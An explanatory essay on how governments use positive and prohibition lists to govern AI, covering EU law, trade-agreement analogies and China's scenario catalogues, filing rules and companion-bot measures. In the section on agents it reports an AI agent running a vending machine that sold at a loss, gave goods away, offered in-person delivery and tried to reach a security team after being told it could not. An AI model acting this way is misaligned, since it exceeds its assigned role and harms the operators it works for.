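# Positive lists and prohibition lists for AI: how China, the European Union and others decide where AI may be used

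## What a list of permitted or forbidden uses does

Governments can use positive lists or prohibition lists to decide where organisations may use artificial intelligence (AI). A positive list names the uses the law permits, and every other use is forbidden until it is added to the list. A prohibition list names the uses the law forbids and allows the rest. Few real rules are purely one or the other, and people use the terms "whitelist" and "negative list" for several different arrangements.

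Suppose a company that manages rented flats wants an AI system to read tenants' repair requests, rank them by urgency and book the plumber, and no AI rule in its country mentions repair requests. Under a positive list, the company must wait until the use is added to the list, while under a prohibition list it may start today without asking anyone. Two governments could therefore agree about every use of AI that either had considered and still give this company opposite answers. Housing law, privacy law and the company's contracts apply in both cases.

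### Four kinds of list

A regulated-use list falls between permission and prohibition. The uses on it are legal but carry extra duties, such as risk management, record-keeping or human oversight. One example is Annex III of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. It covers areas such as education and the administration of justice, and a system meant for one of its listed uses normally counts as "high-risk". The Act also contains a short list of banned practices, so one law can hold both kinds of list. Neither list affects uses it doesn't mention, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that the Act largely does not cover AI systems outside its categories.

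A promotional catalogue names uses that a government would like companies to build, as China's lists of AI "scenarios" do. It looks much like a positive list, which makes any unlisted use illegal. But a use missing from a promotional catalogue is just one that officials did not think to encourage, and other rules determine whether it is legal.

Some government measures require a use of AI instead of permitting or forbidding it. The Global Network Initiative's *Government Interventions in AI*, an overview of how states try to steer the technology, reports that governments have more often required the use of AI than restricted it. Its examples are India's rules for online intermediaries, Britain's Online Safety Act and Vietnam's rules on "toxic content". All three concern the policing of online material, so they are weak evidence for a claim about AI in general.

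### Five features

To compare one list with another, it is enough to know five things about each.

1. The thing listed. This can be a use (ranking job applicants), a system (one company's product), a model (the trained program underneath many products) or an action (making a payment). Some countries keep the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek off government devices, as the Global Network Initiative notes. That is a restriction on a system, and a civil servant can do the same work with a different chatbot.
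2. The default, meaning the rule for whatever the list does not mention.
3. The legal effect of an entry. An entry may permit, permit on conditions, forbid, attach duties, or do nothing in law.
4. Who can change the list, and how fast. A parliament may need years where a ministry needs weeks.
5. The exceptions, including everything that the drafters put outside the list's scope at the start.

The default gets most of the attention in public argument. The older lists below suggest that the other four matter about as much.

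### Food additives, trade in services and market entry

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1333/2008* (2008) on food additives is a very clear example of a positive list. Only additives listed in its annexes may be sold or used in food, and Article 5 forbids anyone to market a food that contains an additive used in any other way. Each entry covers specific uses of an additive, not the substance in general. It gives the additive's name and E number, the foods that may contain it and the conditions of use, so a colouring that is legal in one food can be illegal in another.

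To be added to the list, an additive must raise no safety concern at the proposed level, meet a technological need that no other practicable means can meet, and benefit consumers without misleading them. A harmless additive is therefore refused if nobody needs it. A positive list for AI with the same test of need would require officials to judge whether a product is worth having, as well as whether it is safe.

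Under Article 12 of the same law, if a producer significantly changes the production method or starting materials of a listed additive, the result counts as a different additive and needs a new entry or amended specifications before it can be sold. AI companies often retrain or replace their models, sometimes several times a year. A similar rule in a positive list of AI systems would require new applications for many of these updates, but without it, an updated system could keep the earlier version's approval without anyone having examined it.

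Even the list of permitted food additives has considerable exceptions. Under the carry-over principle, an additive that is legal in one ingredient may be present in the finished dish, though generally not in baby food. The law treats flavourings and processing aids separately. Salt and saffron count as foods, so the list does not restrict a cook who colours rice with saffron.

Trade negotiators have argued about the two techniques for decades. Under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), a World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty from the 1990s, a country opens only the service sectors it lists in a schedule. Under the North American Free Trade Agreement, each country opened everything except what it reserved. Critics of the GATS blamed its positive list for the slow opening of services markets. In *How to Design Trade Agreements in Services*, Adlung and Mamdouh (2013) disagreed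 and argued that the results depended on governments' political will. Under the same GATS technique, governments had gone much further in telecommunications and finance than in other sectors, and countries that joined the WTO later had also made ambitious commitments. Regional agreements had split almost evenly, with 29 using positive lists and 32 using negative ones.

Both men worked in the WTO secretariat, which serves the GATS, so their defence of the agreement's design was to be expected. But others have reached a similar view. In *Means of liberalization and beyond*, Zhang and Sasanabanchakul (2022) reviewed 187 services agreements and concluded that, in theory, either technique can produce a high level of openness if governments want it. They added that the choice usually changes how governments negotiate and consult at home, and they found a growing preference for hybrids. The European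 Commission's explanatory page *Positive and negative listing* also treats the techniques as equivalent in reach. The EU has used negative lists with Canada and Japan, and positive ones with Korea, Singapore and Vietnam.

If every possible use of AI were known, a list of permitted uses and a list prohibiting all the others would allow the same things. The two stop being equivalent when someone invents a use that the drafters did not know about. Trade negotiators face the same problem. According to the European Commission, a country with a negative list can address it by reserving whole sectors in a second annex, which keeps its right to restrict them later even where no restriction exists yet. However, people find new uses for AI much more often than new service sectors appear.

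A second difference is that a trade schedule binds governments. A sector left off the schedule can still be open, but the government has not promised to keep it open. Adlung and Mamdouh cite an estimate that countries' scheduled commitments were about 2.3 times as restrictive as the rules they applied. A positive list addressed to companies, by contrast, makes unlisted uses illegal, and in AI such uses are common. The finding that list type hardly matters in trade is therefore weak evidence about AI rules.

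China's market access negative list is a closer parallel, since it governs which lines of work businesses may enter across the whole economy. The 2025 edition has 106 items across 21 industries. According to UNCTAD's *Investment Policy Monitor*, a database of the United Nations' trade and development body, only six of the categories are fully prohibited, and the rest need government approval. In the terms used above, this "negative list" is a small prohibition list attached to a large set of activities that require a permit. Businesses of all types can enter fields not on the list "on an equal and lawful basis", according to China Daily's *Negative list updated to further ease market access* (2025).

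China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, sets out strict rules for changing the market access negative list in its official note to the 2025 edition, *《市场准入负面清单（2025 年版）》有关情况的说明* (2025). A restriction needs a basis in a law, an administrative regulation, a decision of the State Council (the cabinet) or a local statute. Provincial governments can add temporary measures by issuing a rule, and ministries facing a sudden major risk can add them with approval from the top of the Party and the State Council. No region or ministry may draw up its own negative list.

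Revisions in 2019, 2020, 2022 and 2025 together cut the first national edition's 151 items by about 30 per cent. A State Council report still cited the 2025 version in June 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *China establishes basic framework for unified national market* (2026). The 2025 revision also added items, including operating certificates for civilian drones, except the smallest, and approvals for making and selling e-cigarettes. Separate regulations already contained both restrictions.

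An activity that is not on this list may still be regulated. The National Development and Reform Commission leaves out filing requirements, professional qualifications and rules that apply after a business has entered the market, among other things. Filing means registering with an authority, and the note forbids officials to turn it into a disguised permit. This is a large gap for AI, because developers in China must file security self-assessments with the internet regulator before deployment.

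Businesses can still struggle to enter a field that a prohibition list leaves open. In the National Development and Reform Commission's *国家发展改革委有关负责人就《市场准入负面清单（2025 年版）》答记者问* (2025), a set of questions and answers on the new edition of China's list, an official conceded that businesses still met barriers in such fields, described as "glass doors" and "revolving doors". The agency had by then publicised 115 cases of officials breaching the list. The official also said that companies in new industries often struggled to get in, even where nothing was forbidden, because they lacked technical standards, suitable supervision and places to try things out. A hospital, for example, may be free to buy a diagnostic tool but refuse because no standard exists by which to judge it. A promotional catalogue can fill this gap, which explains why a government whose default is already permissive might publish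 one.

### What a wrong default costs

An opinion piece in the Canadian magazine Policy Options argues that AI regulation should start with prohibitions. It reasons that people work harder to avoid a loss than to secure an equal gain, so firm public disapproval is easier to measure than lukewarm approval, and a government can list what to forbid long before it has fully worked out what good AI is. Its example is the American retailer Target, which broke no law when its predictions from shopping data revealed a teenager's pregnancy to her family. The example also counts against the argument, because the disapproval came only after the harm. The argument gives a good reason to write the bans first, but much less reason to leave all other uses open in the meantime.

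That second decision depends on the price of two mistakes: letting a harmful use run until someone bans it, and holding back a harmless use until someone approves it. The following comparison is an illustration with invented numbers, taken from no regulator or study. For a use that no list mentions, let

- h be the chance that the use is harmful,
- L the loss per month if it is,
- G the gain per month if it is not,
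- t_b the number of months the government needs to ban it,
- t_a the number of months the government needs to approve it.

Under a prohibition list the use starts at once, and the expected loss before a ban is h·L·t_b. Under a positive list the use waits, and the expected gain forgone is (1−h)·G·t_a. The positive list costs less when

h·L·t_b > (1−h)·G·t_a.

Suppose one unlisted use in twenty is harmful (h = 0.05), a harmful use causes a loss of 100 a month, and a harmless one produces a gain of 10. A ban takes twelve months and an approval six. The expected loss per use is then 0.05 × 100 × 12 = 60 under the prohibition list and 0.95 × 10 × 6 = 57 under the positive list, so the positive list is slightly better. If a ban took only six months, the loss under the prohibition list would fall to 30, making it the better choice even though the technology would be just as dangerous.

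If a ban takes twelve months, the positive list leads to smaller losses once h exceeds about 4.8 per cent. If a ban takes six months, that threshold rises to about 9.1 per cent. Hardly anyone could estimate the harmfulness of unknown uses precisely enough to distinguish between those figures. A ministry's speed is easier to observe and improve. Someone who distrusts both defaults might therefore do better to argue about procedure, though t_b includes the time it takes to notice the harm, which procedural reform can't shorten by much if the harm is well hidden.

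The comparison assumes that harm stops once a use is banned, but some harm is permanent, such as the leak of medical records. If each harmful use also does one-off, irreversible damage of 1,000, the prohibition list's loss rises by 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. Even with the fast ban, its total loss is then 80, against 57 for the positive list, so the positive list is again the better choice. For uses that could do very large permanent damage, this term outweighs the others, which is the best argument for requiring permission first.

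It also assumes that companies comply. If those with harmful uses are the most likely to skip the application, a positive list delays honest companies and fails to stop the harmful uses. And it assumes that regulators always reach the right answer if given enough months. In practice, they will approve some harmful uses and refuse some good ones. An official who expects to be blamed for a bad approval, but not for a useful product that never appeared, has an incentive to let t_a grow.

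### General-purpose systems and agents

Lists of permitted or forbidden uses assume that a regulator can say what a system's use is. General-purpose systems make that hard, because each can serve many uses, most of them not chosen by its maker. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) contrasts them with older, task-specific systems. The developer of a task-specific system starts from one task and from data with known right answers, so an evaluator can test the system on that task and expect it to be used only for that, and the product can have a single entry on a list. A language model can screen job applicants, write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce computer code, which raise concerns about discrimination, unsuitable content, leaked client secrets and security holes respectively. With a positive list, a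 regulator must either approve such a model for everything at once or approve uses singly and trust customers to keep to them. With a prohibition list, almost any capable model can do something forbidden, and regulators have to find the customer who uses it that way. Wang and colleagues still recommend regulating uses and their effects, because rules aimed at the model itself are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (Park, 2023) similarly proposes separating the training of a model from its deployment for a specific task, and setting objectives task by task. Both proposals seem right about where the harm arises, but they depend on the regulator knowing what thousands of customers are doing, and a use can still fit no category, as deepfakes fit none of the EU's high-risk categories.

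Agents add a further difficulty because what a listed use involves can change while the agent runs. An agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as sending messages or making payments, with limited human direction. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with a modest example. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. The model found suppliers and adjusted its stock sensibly, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, offered to deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer, and tried to contact the company's security team when told that it could not. A later version did better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. "Running a vending machine" would have been an accurate entry on any list, but nobody could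 have predicted behaviour like this from it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act tacitly assumes systems with clear bounds at deployment and fairly stable risks afterwards, and that agents fit neither assumption well. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that an agent's high-risk status under the Act depends on its field of application and not on its architecture, so a provider has to ask what its customers will do with the agent and what uses are reasonably foreseeable. That is a fair question for a narrow product, but for an agent that takes instructions in plain language the answer may be "most office work". A regulator could instead list actions, for example by requiring a person's consent before any payment. That rule would apply whatever the agent's purpose, but it would treat an order for soft drinks and the transfer of someone's savings alike unless the drafters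 added amounts, recipients and circumstances, and they would then be describing uses again.

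## China's scenario catalogues

Since 2022, Chinese ministries, provinces and cities have published long lists of AI "scenarios", meaning named uses of AI in named settings. These lists are promotional catalogues, and a company breaks no rule if its product is missing from them. They are easy to mistake for lists of permitted uses because Chinese businesses often need prior approval. In some cities, though, the catalogues do determine which projects can get public money.

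### National policy since 2022

Six ministries, led by the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), set out the idea in their *Guiding Opinions on Accelerating Scenario Innovation to Promote the High-Quality Development* (2022). "Opinions" of this kind are policy guidance, mostly for lower levels of government, and this one uses the verbs "encourage", "explore" and "support" throughout. The ministries thought AI companies had too few places to try out their products. They encouraged local governments, large companies and industry associations to collect scenarios and regularly publish lists of them, so that support for AI would shift from "providing policies" and "providing projects" to "providing opportunities". Their examples included rubber tapping, vending machines and container transport in ports. They also suggested open competitions, in which anybody may offer a solution to a published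 problem, and vouchers to make computing power cheaper.

In August 2025 the cabinet set more ambitious goals in its opinions on "AI Plus", a programme to bring AI into most of the economy and public services. The State Council (2025) wanted the "penetration rate" of agents and new smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It did not explain alongside the targets whether the rate counts people, companies or devices. For scenarios, it called for better guidelines, evaluations of how far organisations had opened theirs to suppliers, incentives, and "fault tolerance", meaning more leniency when a trial fails. A government with such targets has little reason to forbid every use it has not anticipated.

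Three months later the State Council's General Office issued opinions devoted entirely to scenarios. According to Xinhua's *China unveils guideline to accelerate creation of scenarios for new tech, products* (2025), they define scenarios as "specific situations for the testing of new technologies, products and business models" and select 22 fields in which to develop them. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported that officials at a press briefing on 10 November said they would also revise outdated regulations to make innovation easier. Global Trade Alert, a database of government measures that affect trade, classes the opinions as state aid in its entry *China* (2025).

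Individual ministries have their own versions. The national health authorities issued a guide to AI scenarios in November 2024. A year later, the National Health Commission and four other bodies issued opinions that name 24 key applications, according to *对外开放焦点透视* (2025), a policy digest from the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing. The opinions both promote AI in health and set out plans to supervise it, including review systems, risk warnings and protection of patients' privacy.

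The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and seven other bodies aim to spread 500 "typical application scenarios" for AI in factories by 2027, along with 1,000 industrial agents and 1,000 model enterprises. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which sets these targets, also encourages local governments to hand out vouchers for computing power and model use. The 500 scenarios are a target for officials, and factories may also use AI in ways not on the list. China's 2026 policy on AI agents lists 19 scenarios.

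### What an entry contains

The local lists are much more specific than the national policies, and they differ from one another.

| | Xiamen, March 2025 | Guangdong, first batch, April 2025 | Shenzhen, fifth batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 110 opportunities, by the city's count | 30 types of use in four sectors | 100 scenarios |
| Who wants the system | A named office | Nobody in particular | A named office or company |
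| Contact person | Yes, with a telephone number | No | Yes, with a telephone number |
| What a supplier can get | A contact for a possible sale | Help with matching and publicity | Computing power and testing, a joint project, a trial or a purchase |

The port city of Xiamen, in south-east China, has a list of requests from 16 city departments and 18 district ones (Xiamen City Data Administration, 2025). The notice gives the total as 110, but its tables have 114 rows. Each row lists the office, the name of the scenario, the need, the expected result and an official to call. The city's botanical garden, for example, wants a solar-powered machine to clear rubbish off a lake and two reservoirs. Staff now do this by hand, which is risky, and they sometimes miss places. Huli District wants sensors in its public toilets that would control the ventilation and show on a phone which ones are free.

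Some rows look hastily written. Huli District entered the same sentence under "core requirements" and "expected results" for a system to teach traditional crafts. Another district's entire description of its need was "Virtual press conferences". These flaws matter little in an advertisement, since an interested company can call and ask for details, but they would be serious if the wording set the limit of what the law allowed.

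Most of the Xiamen entries concern paperwork, customer service, teaching or maintenance, but several are for surveillance. Entry 23, from Huli District, is called "Important person behavior trajectory prediction". The district wants to combine police, transport and community data to model the movements of "persons of concern", predict when the risk they pose is rising, and generate plans for watching them. It expects more accurate early warning of "mass incidents", an official term for protests and other unrest. The table lists this request between a flood-response system and a tool for predicting school enrolment. Under other entries, AI would analyse video from "Sharp Eyes", a mass surveillance camera programme, to find leaking pipes, illegal building and untidy streets.

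The Xiamen administration wrote that it had chosen the entries after "careful review, and rigorous screening", but it published no criteria, and the catalogue has no column on risk. The listing of Huli's prediction system is therefore good evidence that a district office wanted the system, but no evidence that anyone had examined whether it would be accurate, fair or lawful.

The fifth batch from the Shenzhen Bureau of Industry and Information Technology, *“城市+AI”应用场景清单（第五批）*, has 50 scenarios from government offices, 30 from state-owned companies and 20 from advanced manufacturing. The second government entry comes from the social security bureau, which pays for the treatment of people injured at work. It wants a system that reads medical invoices and itemised bills and picks out treatments unrelated to the injury. The bureau expects the system to speed up its checks and protect the insurance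 fund, and hopes other cities will copy it.

Two of the Shenzhen entries, both from Guangming District, are about what people post online. One is for a tool to detect rumours in pictures and videos, including rumours made with AI. The district's Party propaganda department and the data bureau jointly requested the other, a tool that would predict which public concerns are about to attract attention, write different content for different platforms, and measure how well the response worked.

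The catalogues set explicit terms for suppliers. For the government scenarios, a city innovation centre offers computing power, testing and help with promotion, as far as its capacity allows, and ideas must succeed in experiments before real use. For the state-owned companies, the Shenzhen bureau marked only nine of the 30 entries as purchases and the rest as trials. Some of the manufacturing entries give detailed technical requirements. The technology arm of the delivery company SF wants a robot arm that can load at least 1,400 parcels an hour and succeed with 99 per cent of them.

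Guangdong, the province that contains Shenzhen, published a different kind of document, without buyers' names or telephone numbers. *关于发布“人工智能+”应用场景（第一批）的通知* (2025), from a provincial office for the AI and robotics industry, describes ten types of use in manufacturing, ten in health care, five in education and five in safety. The office told the departments responsible for each sector to open up scenarios, and promised to help with coordination, matching and publicity.

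One of Guangdong's types, "intelligent teaching assistance", includes cameras that analyse pupils' expressions, movements and body language in real time, so teachers can see who is paying attention and adjust the lesson. Another involves inferring pupils' emotions from their faces and voices as part of assessing them. The EU AI Act generally bans emotion recognition in schools. Education officials and suppliers can tell from Guangdong's listing that the province would welcome such cameras, though the listing does not give schools a right to install them.

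### What a listing does in law

The Xiamen, Guangdong and Shenzhen lists have no equivalent of the article that makes the EU's list of food additives binding. They do not ban unlisted uses, set penalties, or provide a procedure for companies to apply to have their products added.

The catalogues would also contradict one another if they were positive lists. Guangdong's 30 types cover four sectors, which do not include the courts. But in the list from Shenzhen, a city in Guangdong, the intermediate court asks for an agent to help judges sort through case files, and the statistics bureau asks for a system that can explain changes in economic growth. If the provincial list were exhaustive, the court would be requesting an illegal use of AI.

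The Shenzhen list also contains the same use more than once. The city's port group and its expressway group each ask, in almost the same words, for a system that finds unlawful, risky or unfavourable clauses in contracts. A list of permissions would need only one entry for contract checking, but Shenzhen's list has two because two customers want it.

The rules for China's market access negative list give another reason to doubt that a city office could create a positive list this way. They allow only certain legal instruments to restrict entry to a line of business, and a data bureau's notice inviting AI companies to get in touch is not one of them.

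Chinese experts on the catalogues describe them as a way to open markets. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, reviewed the practice of Chinese cities in *以场景之势 聚创新之力* (2026). It argues that scenario projects push regulators to apply the principle that businesses may enter any field the law does not prohibit. The review mentions one "whitelist", a 2025 pilot in the city of Rizhao that covers 18 "industry scenarios" such as off-road machinery and new forms of employment. Authorities there use it to supervise businesses less intrusively, rather than to list permitted uses.

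The company that wanted AI to sort tenants' repair requests would therefore learn little about its legal position from Xiamen's catalogue. The nearest entry is the housing bureau's request for a tool to help people search for flats and settle disputes. Repair requests are absent because no office asked for such a system in March 2025. The company would still have to check China's binding rules, which require many AI services to file with the internet regulator and in some places restrict schools to whitelisted tools.

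A listing is not a permit either. A hospital in Xiamen still needs any approval that medical law requires, even though the city's health commission has listed "assisted clinical diagnosis". In a few fields, however, taking part in a scenario project can change what a company may do. CAICT describes projects in which authorities adjust or set aside existing rules for a limited time and place, and mentions 60 square kilometres of test roads for automated driving in Yizhuang, a district of Beijing. A company may need to join such a project before it can operate at all, but that restriction comes from traffic law and similar rules, and would exist without a catalogue.

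### Public money and officials' targets

A list with no legal force over companies can still influence what they build, especially if the government is a large customer. Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, approves publicly funded scenarios only if they are on the city's lists, according to CAICT. City bodies must also reserve at least 30 per cent of their yearly spending on goods for scenario projects. The catalogue therefore works as a positive list for public money in Wuxi. A city office can't use public funds to build an unlisted scenario until somebody adds it, although a private company there may use an unlisted system.

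Other places use subsidies. Anhui province pays up to 10 million yuan towards an AI scenario project chosen by open competition. Beijing's Haidian District will pay up to the full budget of a public-service project in advance, and up to 30 per cent of the budget of a commercial one. Hefei, Anhui's capital, reserves 5 per cent of the budget of government-funded and state-company projects for new scenarios. Large companies that are the first to try a new product in certain industries can receive funding, and Hefei may release them from liability if something goes wrong.

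The exemption is meant for managers who fear being blamed for a failed trial, and it probably does make them bolder. But it also gives them less reason to be careful, and it does nothing for people harmed by a faulty system. Whether the exemption is worthwhile depends on the scenario. If a trial of a contract checker fails, a state company loses some money and is embarrassed, while a mistake by a system that predicts unrest could put an innocent person under surveillance.

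CAICT also thinks companies can learn a city's priorities for the next three to five years from its list. Chengdu's list for the electronics industry has 209 opportunities, which the city values at more than 150 billion yuan in total. But the institute advises cities on how to develop scenarios, so it is not a neutral judge of them, and it does not compare similar cities with and without catalogues. The budgets and approval rules are good evidence that officials can steer deployment, but they don't show how many of the same systems the cities would have bought anyway.

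The lists also have more influence in some sectors than in others. By CAICT's estimate, 38 per cent of the new digital scenarios in Chinese cities are in public services and another 31 per cent in city administration, where the buyer is usually the state or an organisation close to it. A restaurant owner who wants a chatbot to take bookings can ignore the lists, but a supplier of hospital or police software has to take them seriously.

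Targets put pressure on the officials themselves. In December 2025 the government of Chongqing promised in its *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025) to pass the 70 per cent mark for agents and smart devices in 2026, a year before the national deadline, and to exceed 80 per cent in 2027. The following May, its *重庆市加快场景培育和开放推动新场景大规模应用行动方案* (2026) added yearly targets of at least 2,000 scenario opportunities and 200 events to bring buyers and suppliers together. Officials can meet a target for opportunities by publishing more of them, whether or not anybody builds the systems. Beijing's *北京市加快推动场景培育和开放应用工作方案* uses a measure that is harder to inflate, aiming for 200 new technologies and products in actual use by 2028, as well as 100 model scenarios at city level.

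More than 100 cities and industrial parks published scenario lists or policies between 2023 and 2025, but there are few figures on what happened to the entries. According to CAICT, Nanjing had published over 5,300 scenarios by the end of 2025 and had completed 53 "key" ones, or about 1 per cent. The true share is probably higher, since the 53 may leave out smaller projects, and the total includes energy and other fields as well as AI.

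For each year from 2026 to 2028, Xiamen's city government intends to plan 300 scenarios, turn 200 of them into real opportunities for suppliers, and see 100 built, according to the *厦门市加快场景培育和开放推动新场景大规模应用的实施方案（2026—2028 年）* (2026). The city therefore expects about two thirds of its planned scenarios not to be built, or at least to take longer than a year. Counting catalogue entries would overstate how much AI Chinese authorities use, including for surveillance. The catalogue contains no contracts or tenders, which one would need to find out whether Huli District ever got its system for predicting people's movements.

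## China's binding rules on AI services and uses

A Chinese company can legally sell an AI product that no scenario catalogue mentions, but it may have to satisfy the internet regulator before the public can use it. Most of the binding rules apply to a service as a whole, while some apply only to one setting, such as schools, or to one kind of use, such as AI companionship.

### Filing before launch

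The filing system began with recommendation algorithms. Since March 2022, providers of algorithms that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to act together have had to file them with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and assess their safety. Rules on synthetic text, voices and images extended the filing duty in January 2023, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), a lawyers' guide to Chinese AI regulation. Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, extended it to chatbots. These measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so a firm that builds a model only for its own staff does not have to file it.

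The tests mainly check what a model writes. In 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published basic security requirements under which developers had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Most of the risks are kinds of forbidden or harmful content, such as incitement to subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90 per cent of a sample of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a second set that it should answer. The second set included questions about China's political system and history, so a developer could not pass by making the model refuse all political questions.

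The CAC counted 302 generative AI services that had completed filing by the end of 2024, and 346 by the end of March 2025. An application that calls a filed model can use a lighter registration with the regulator's local office, so these totals leave out many products built on the same models.

Filing therefore produces a positive list of services. A chatbot subject to the filing duty cannot lawfully open to the public until its provider has filed it, but customers can then put it to uses that nobody tested. The company that wants AI to sort tenants' repair requests could build on a filed model, though nobody at the CAC would have considered whether the model can tell a burst pipe from a dripping tap.

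For a company that can't launch until the regulator accepts its filing, the procedure is much like getting a permit. But the company doesn't have to apply separately for each use, which for a general-purpose system would mean thousands of applications.

### Schools and government offices

The Ministry of Education's 2025 guidelines on generative AI in primary and secondary schools called for whitelists (positive lists) of approved tools, so a chatbot that is legal for the general public can still be off limits in a classroom. The guidelines also set limits by age. Primary school pupils should not use open-ended content generation on their own, and older pupils get more freedom at each stage. A teacher therefore has to check both that a tool is approved and that pupils of that age may use it as planned. Neither rule does much about homework, because pupils can use the same chatbot on a parent's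 phone.

In April 2026 the ministry and four other bodies issued a broader plan, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated. CSET's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026) mostly promotes AI, including automated marking, exam supervision, data profiles of students and analysis of how teachers behave in class. It contains no whitelist or age limits. On safety, the five bodies want security reviews of education models, assessment standards for applications, and closer management of what enters campuses. They also intend to improve "assessment and filing", but do not specify who must file or what happens to unfiled products.

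The ministries also plan to select agents for different roles and scenarios in education and put the best ones on national platforms. The plan does not limit schools to the selected agents, but a place on the platforms would be a valuable endorsement, and cautious head teachers might well treat the selection as a whitelist.

The CAC and the National Development and Reform Commission issued separate guidelines for government offices in October 2025. CSET's translation, *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2026), sets out 13 scenarios in four groups: public services, social governance, office work and decision support. The scenarios include answering citizens' questions, drafting documents, inspecting bridges and gas pipes from camera footage, predicting market risks and giving early warning of disasters.

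The guidelines do not forbid uses outside the 13 scenarios, although the list resembles one of permitted uses. Departments "may select among" these "main reference scenarios", and the guidelines describe themselves as "a work orientation and basic reference". Predicting individual people's movements is not one of the 13, for example, but that omission alone would not stop Huli District in Xiamen from building the system it advertised for.

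The guidelines are stricter about which products an office uses and who may build them. For widely applicable tasks with plenty of data, such as answering questions and drafting, departments should adopt only market-tested products that have completed CAC filing. The filing list thus becomes a positive list for government buyers. For specialised tasks such as law enforcement, departments may train models on their own data. Governments at county level and below should in principle use the models of the level above instead of building their own, even for listed uses.

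The guidelines limit models to a "supportive" role and require each department to define the boundaries of their use, but they do not list decisions that officials must make themselves. In the law enforcement scenario, a model retrieves the legal basis and similar precedents, then recommends how to handle the case. An official who accepts every recommendation still formally makes the decisions but leaves most of the judgement to the model. For services to the public, departments must review content, but they may choose among manual review, automated risk control and cross-checks between several models, so a person need not read every answer.

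The firmest limit is that officials may not enter state secrets, work secrets or sensitive information into unclassified models, whatever the task. This prohibition on a kind of input is easier to apply than a rule about "support", because a clerk can usually see whether a document is marked secret. The guidelines also warn departments against "forced or ineffective usage" of AI, which is sensible because cities have promised to meet adoption targets.

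### Bans on humanlike services

China's first rules devoted to AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026. The CAC and four other bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security, had issued them in April as the *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services* (2026). They apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to offer the public "sustained emotional interaction", such as care or companionship. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, and education and research tools, as long as these involve no such interaction. The December 2025 draft was broader. It covered any emotional interaction with a humanlike system, and its article on scope had no such exclusions.

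The main prohibitions are these.

| What a provider may not do | Whom the rule protects |
|---|---|
| Generate content that endangers national security, violates "core socialist values", or spreads rumours, pornography or violence | Everyone |
| Encourage, glorify or hint at self-harm or suicide, or abuse users verbally | All users |
| Coax users into revealing secrets or personal information | All users |
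| Flatter users excessively, so that they become dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer | All users |
| Manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful interests | All users |
| Make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' minds or cause addiction | All users |
| Generate content that could lead to dangerous imitation, extreme emotions or bad habits | Minors |
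| Offer virtual partners, virtual relatives or other intimate relationships | Minors |
| Offer any other humanlike service without a guardian's consent | Children under 14 |

Only the last two rows of the table forbid a use regardless of how the company designs the service. For example, a company may not offer a virtual boyfriend to a 15-year-old. Offering one to a 30-year-old is legal unless it does something else the table prohibits, and most of those prohibitions depend on what the system produces or how it affects someone. A provider therefore can't check whether it complies just by looking up its product on a list. It has to monitor conversations, which is awkward because the rule also protects privacy.

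For adults, AI companionship is a regulated use. Providers must make clear that the user is talking to a machine, give a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, and intervene when a user appears to be at risk of suicide. They must file their algorithms and send a safety assessment to the provincial regulator when they launch a service, add humanlike functions, or reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check the paperwork and reject services that break the rules.

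Officials had some reason to worry. In a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, cited in Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), over 20 per cent said they only wanted to chat with AI and not with real people. The survey can't show whether AI caused this or whether lonely children turned to AI. The safety assessment may not do much to find out, because it covers eight areas, including users' ages and time spent, but not emotional dependence, as Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out. The measures also encourage companionship for elderly people, so the government does not regard emotional attachment to a machine as harmful in itself.

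### What ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew

Three of China's biggest chatbot apps removed their custom characters around the deadline. Tencent's Yuanbao did so on 30 June. According to *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026), Alibaba announced that Qwen would disable humanlike and user-made characters on 10 July and its wider "agent" functions on 15 July, and ByteDance's Doubao would also close its own on 15 July. In March, Doubao had about 345 million monthly users and Qwen about 166 million.

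The apps called these characters "agents", but they mostly held conversations. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026) distinguishes them from agents that shop, book or automate work, and lists role-play, language learning and writing among their uses. Li Linlin, a 24-year-old interviewed for Associated Press' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days when he disappeared.

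The measures did not require all of this. No article bans characters that adults make for themselves, and an English tutor with a name and a cheerful manner would normally fall under the exclusion for education. The best evidence is that ByteDance invited Doubao users to move to Maoxiang, a companion app it also owns, where they could keep creating characters. It would hardly have done so if it believed such characters were illegal.

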